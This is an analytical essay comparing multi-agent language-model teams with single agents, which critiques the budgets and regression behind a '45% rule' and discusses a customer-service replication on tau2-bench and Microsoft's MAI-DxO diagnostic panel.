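In Minecraft, one agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The team spent its effort on coordination that the job didn't need, since the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

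Cancelling a booking is more like the wall than the financial research, because each step depends on the one before. The agent has to read the record, apply the policy, get the customer's consent and then act.

### Whether the budgets matched

Kim and colleagues write that they gave all systems the same tools, prompts and computing budget, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The step limits don't clearly support this. A single agent could take at most ten steps. Each of the three agents in the decentralised team could take three steps in each of three rounds, or 27 in total for the team, and the centralised team could take up to 45.

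| | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The reported token efficiency raises the same doubt. The centralised team solved about as many tasks as one agent but had less than a third as many successes per token, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens.

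If the teams did get more computation, their losses in Minecraft are worse than they look. The extra computation would also make the gain in financial research harder to interpret, because a single agent allowed 30 or 40 steps might have read more of the sources too.

### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a coordination tax. If an orchestrator and three agents share 4,800 tokens equally, each has 1,200 and uses some of them for messages. A formula fitted to their results predicts that a team of ten would take about 157 turns. This extrapolates well beyond the three or four agents in most of their teams, but it shows why a fixed budget soon leaves each agent few tokens for reasoning as teams grow.

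Messages also leave out details. If B reads the booking record and reports only that the customer is "not eligible", the orchestrator can't tell whether B checked the insurance, the booking date or both. An agent working alone still has the record in its context.

Agents may share too little with their teammates even when they are willing to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where helping the others had no downside and they were instructed to do it. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

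Agents can also end up with different views of the task. Suppose A moves the customer to a later flight while C is working out a refund from the record it read a minute earlier. C may reason correctly but still calculate a refund for a booking that no longer exists.

A well-designed shared state can avoid some of these drawbacks. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a team of agents that write and verify programs, splitting the job into subgoals and sharing their progress. With GPT-5, giving one copy of this team more calls worked better than starting a second copy until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, that threshold was about 22 calls. This shows that the team could keep using a larger budget, but not how many more problems it solved than a single agent with the same number of calls.

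The amplification figures, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. They don't count wrong results, though people often quote them as if they did. By the averages above, the independent team failed on 63.0% of tasks and one agent on 53.4%, a ratio of only 1.18. Kim and colleagues give a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for amplification measured by failed tasks. When they controlled for other features of the teams, the log-based measure had no significant effect on success.

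Checking changed which errors occurred. Single agents contradicted themselves in 12.3% to 18.7% of cases, compared with 9.1% for centralised teams. They failed to use earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Teams also misunderstood messages and had conflicts over who does what, which cannot happen with one agent. These errors appeared in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid structure.

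### The 45% rule

The study's main practical advice is that adding agents tends to stop paying once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that predicts success from measured features of the model, task and team. In the regression's standardised units, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × (the single agent's success rate).

This is zero when the success rate is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

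The 0.040 is too uncertain to locate the threshold precisely, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

Results on the same benchmark also resemble one another, so 260 configurations provide less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the term behind the rule was no longer significant (p = 0.105). They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor (p = 0.004). But that result only shows that systems do better on tasks that one agent already does well, which would be true even if extra agents helped equally at every level of single-agent success.

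The full regression explains 37.3% of the variation in success across held-out configurations. A version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the coordination measures together add little.

In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat one agent. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error was about 20 points, and the data used for the regression included these results. Across the six benchmark averages, the best team did better than one agent on all three where one agent scored below 45%, and worse on two of the three where it scored above. Nearly all of the gain came from financial research, so the threshold may partly reflect which tasks could be divided.

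Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Teams could still help strong models, at least where a single agent still scored at or below the threshold. But the regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, and it was best for none of them. The claim that the regression selects the best structure in 87% of held-out configurations applies to benchmarks used to fit it.

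*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and no longer as a universal principle.

### A test with customers

None of the six benchmarks involves a customer who supplies information gradually. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tests the rule on τ²-bench, which does. Yang and Shi, at the University of Pennsylvania, took no part in the original study and registered their plan in advance.

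Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that used the tools, and a policy advisor. All three ran on the same model as the single agent. Each system attempted 50 tasks three times in each domain. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the single agent and then by the team.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 42.7 → 45.3 | 68.0 → 44.7 | 32.7 → 19.3 |
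| GPT-5-mini | 74.7 → 58.0 | 76.0 → 48.0 | 77.3 → 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7 → 62.7 | 77.3 → 41.3 | 34.0 → 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 → 55.3 | 80.0 → 25.3 | 91.3 → 10.7 |

The team did worse in 11 of these 12 combinations, and the small gain in the other could be due to chance. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 94.7% to 23.3% on telecom.

The 45% rule correctly predicted that the team would do worse wherever a single agent scored clearly above the threshold. For the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below it, the rule predicted a gain, but the team lost 13 and 22 points. Always using one agent would have been right every time. Single agents also scored above 45% in most of the tests, even though most of the models were small and cheap.

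The team lost despite having a fair budget. Yang and Shi let it write four times as much text as the single agent wrote in one of its longer conversations, and in a typical conversation it used about three to six times as much as the single agent. It still reached the limit in 34% of conversations. When they removed the limit in three combinations, the team matched the single agent in one by using 5.5 times as many tokens, stayed ten points behind in another, and still roughly tied in the airline case where it had tied before.

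The extra agents made little difference to forbidden changes. Across 1,950 conversations per system, the single agents made a change that was not due in 55 failed conversations and the teams in 43, a difference that chance could easily explain. Failures to make a change that was due rose from 126 with single agents to 268 with teams, not counting those where the budget ran out. The count of forbidden changes covers only tasks where no change was due, so cancelling the wrong one of two bookings would fall under other failures. Other failures fell from 407 to 205, partly because so many conversations ended early.

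A design fault makes these losses hard to generalise. The orchestrator never saw the list of tools or the arguments they take. It often ordered the database agent to use tools that did not exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orders for changes exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the list raised that share to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the list included.

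The agents also deliberated little. The policy advisor spoke only when the orchestrator asked it a question, which happened in at most 21 of 150 conversations with the GPT-5 models. Neither the advisor nor the database agent could veto a change. The experiment therefore tests the division of work much more than critique. This helps to explain why NOD, in which a stronger model reviews critical actions, improved on a single agent on the same benchmark.

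To separate the two, Yang and Shi had one agent follow the team's routine. At every turn, the agent wrote a plan, quoted the relevant policy, drafted an action and reviewed the draft before acting. It had the same budget as the team and could see the tools.

| Test | Plain agent | One agent with plan and review | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| Telecom, GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
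| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

On telecom, one agent with the routine beat the team, so the loss came from dividing the work or from hiding the tools from the planner. But the routine used about five times as many tokens as the plain agent, with no detectable improvement. For these small models, it may have been better to skip the routine or to put the extra budget toward a stronger model.

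The choice of model for the simulated customer also matters. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead of GPT-5.2, the GPT-5-nano team beat one agent by ten points on airline tasks. This was the only clear gain for a team in the study, and Yang and Shi note that it was one of many comparisons.

In programming, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

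### A panel that debates medical tests

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a better candidate for deliberation because each step can be expensive. A language model plays a panel of physicians with different roles. One is a devil's advocate who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduces the system, evaluates it on cases that unfold step by step, with the panel deciding what to ask and which tests to order before it settles on a diagnosis.

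According to its developers, the system was more accurate than off-the-shelf language models and cut estimated medical costs by more than half. They also report that it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, but that comparison is irrelevant to whether a panel beats one agent.

The costs here are those of the medical care. To assess premise 6, we would also need to know how many tokens the panel used, and whether one agent given as many tokens and told to avoid unnecessary tests would have done as well. The cost of the tokens may hardly matter in this case. If debating a scan costs $1 and the scan costs $1,000, the panel covers its cost by preventing one unnecessary scan for every thousand it debates, provided it does not also block scans that patients need.

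By the same calculation, if a wrong cancellation costs the airline 400 and a review costs 1, review pays for itself if it prevents one wrong cancellation per 400 reviews and blocks few valid ones. A team that runs throughout the conversation has to coordinate even while the agent is only looking up a flight.

The developers credit the panel's roles together with two other features. The system estimates the cost of further tests between rounds, and it combines the answers of several models. Even without debate or a devil's advocate, the cost estimates could reduce spending and the combined answers could raise accuracy. To measure what the two critics add, an experiment would have to remove their roles and keep the other two features.
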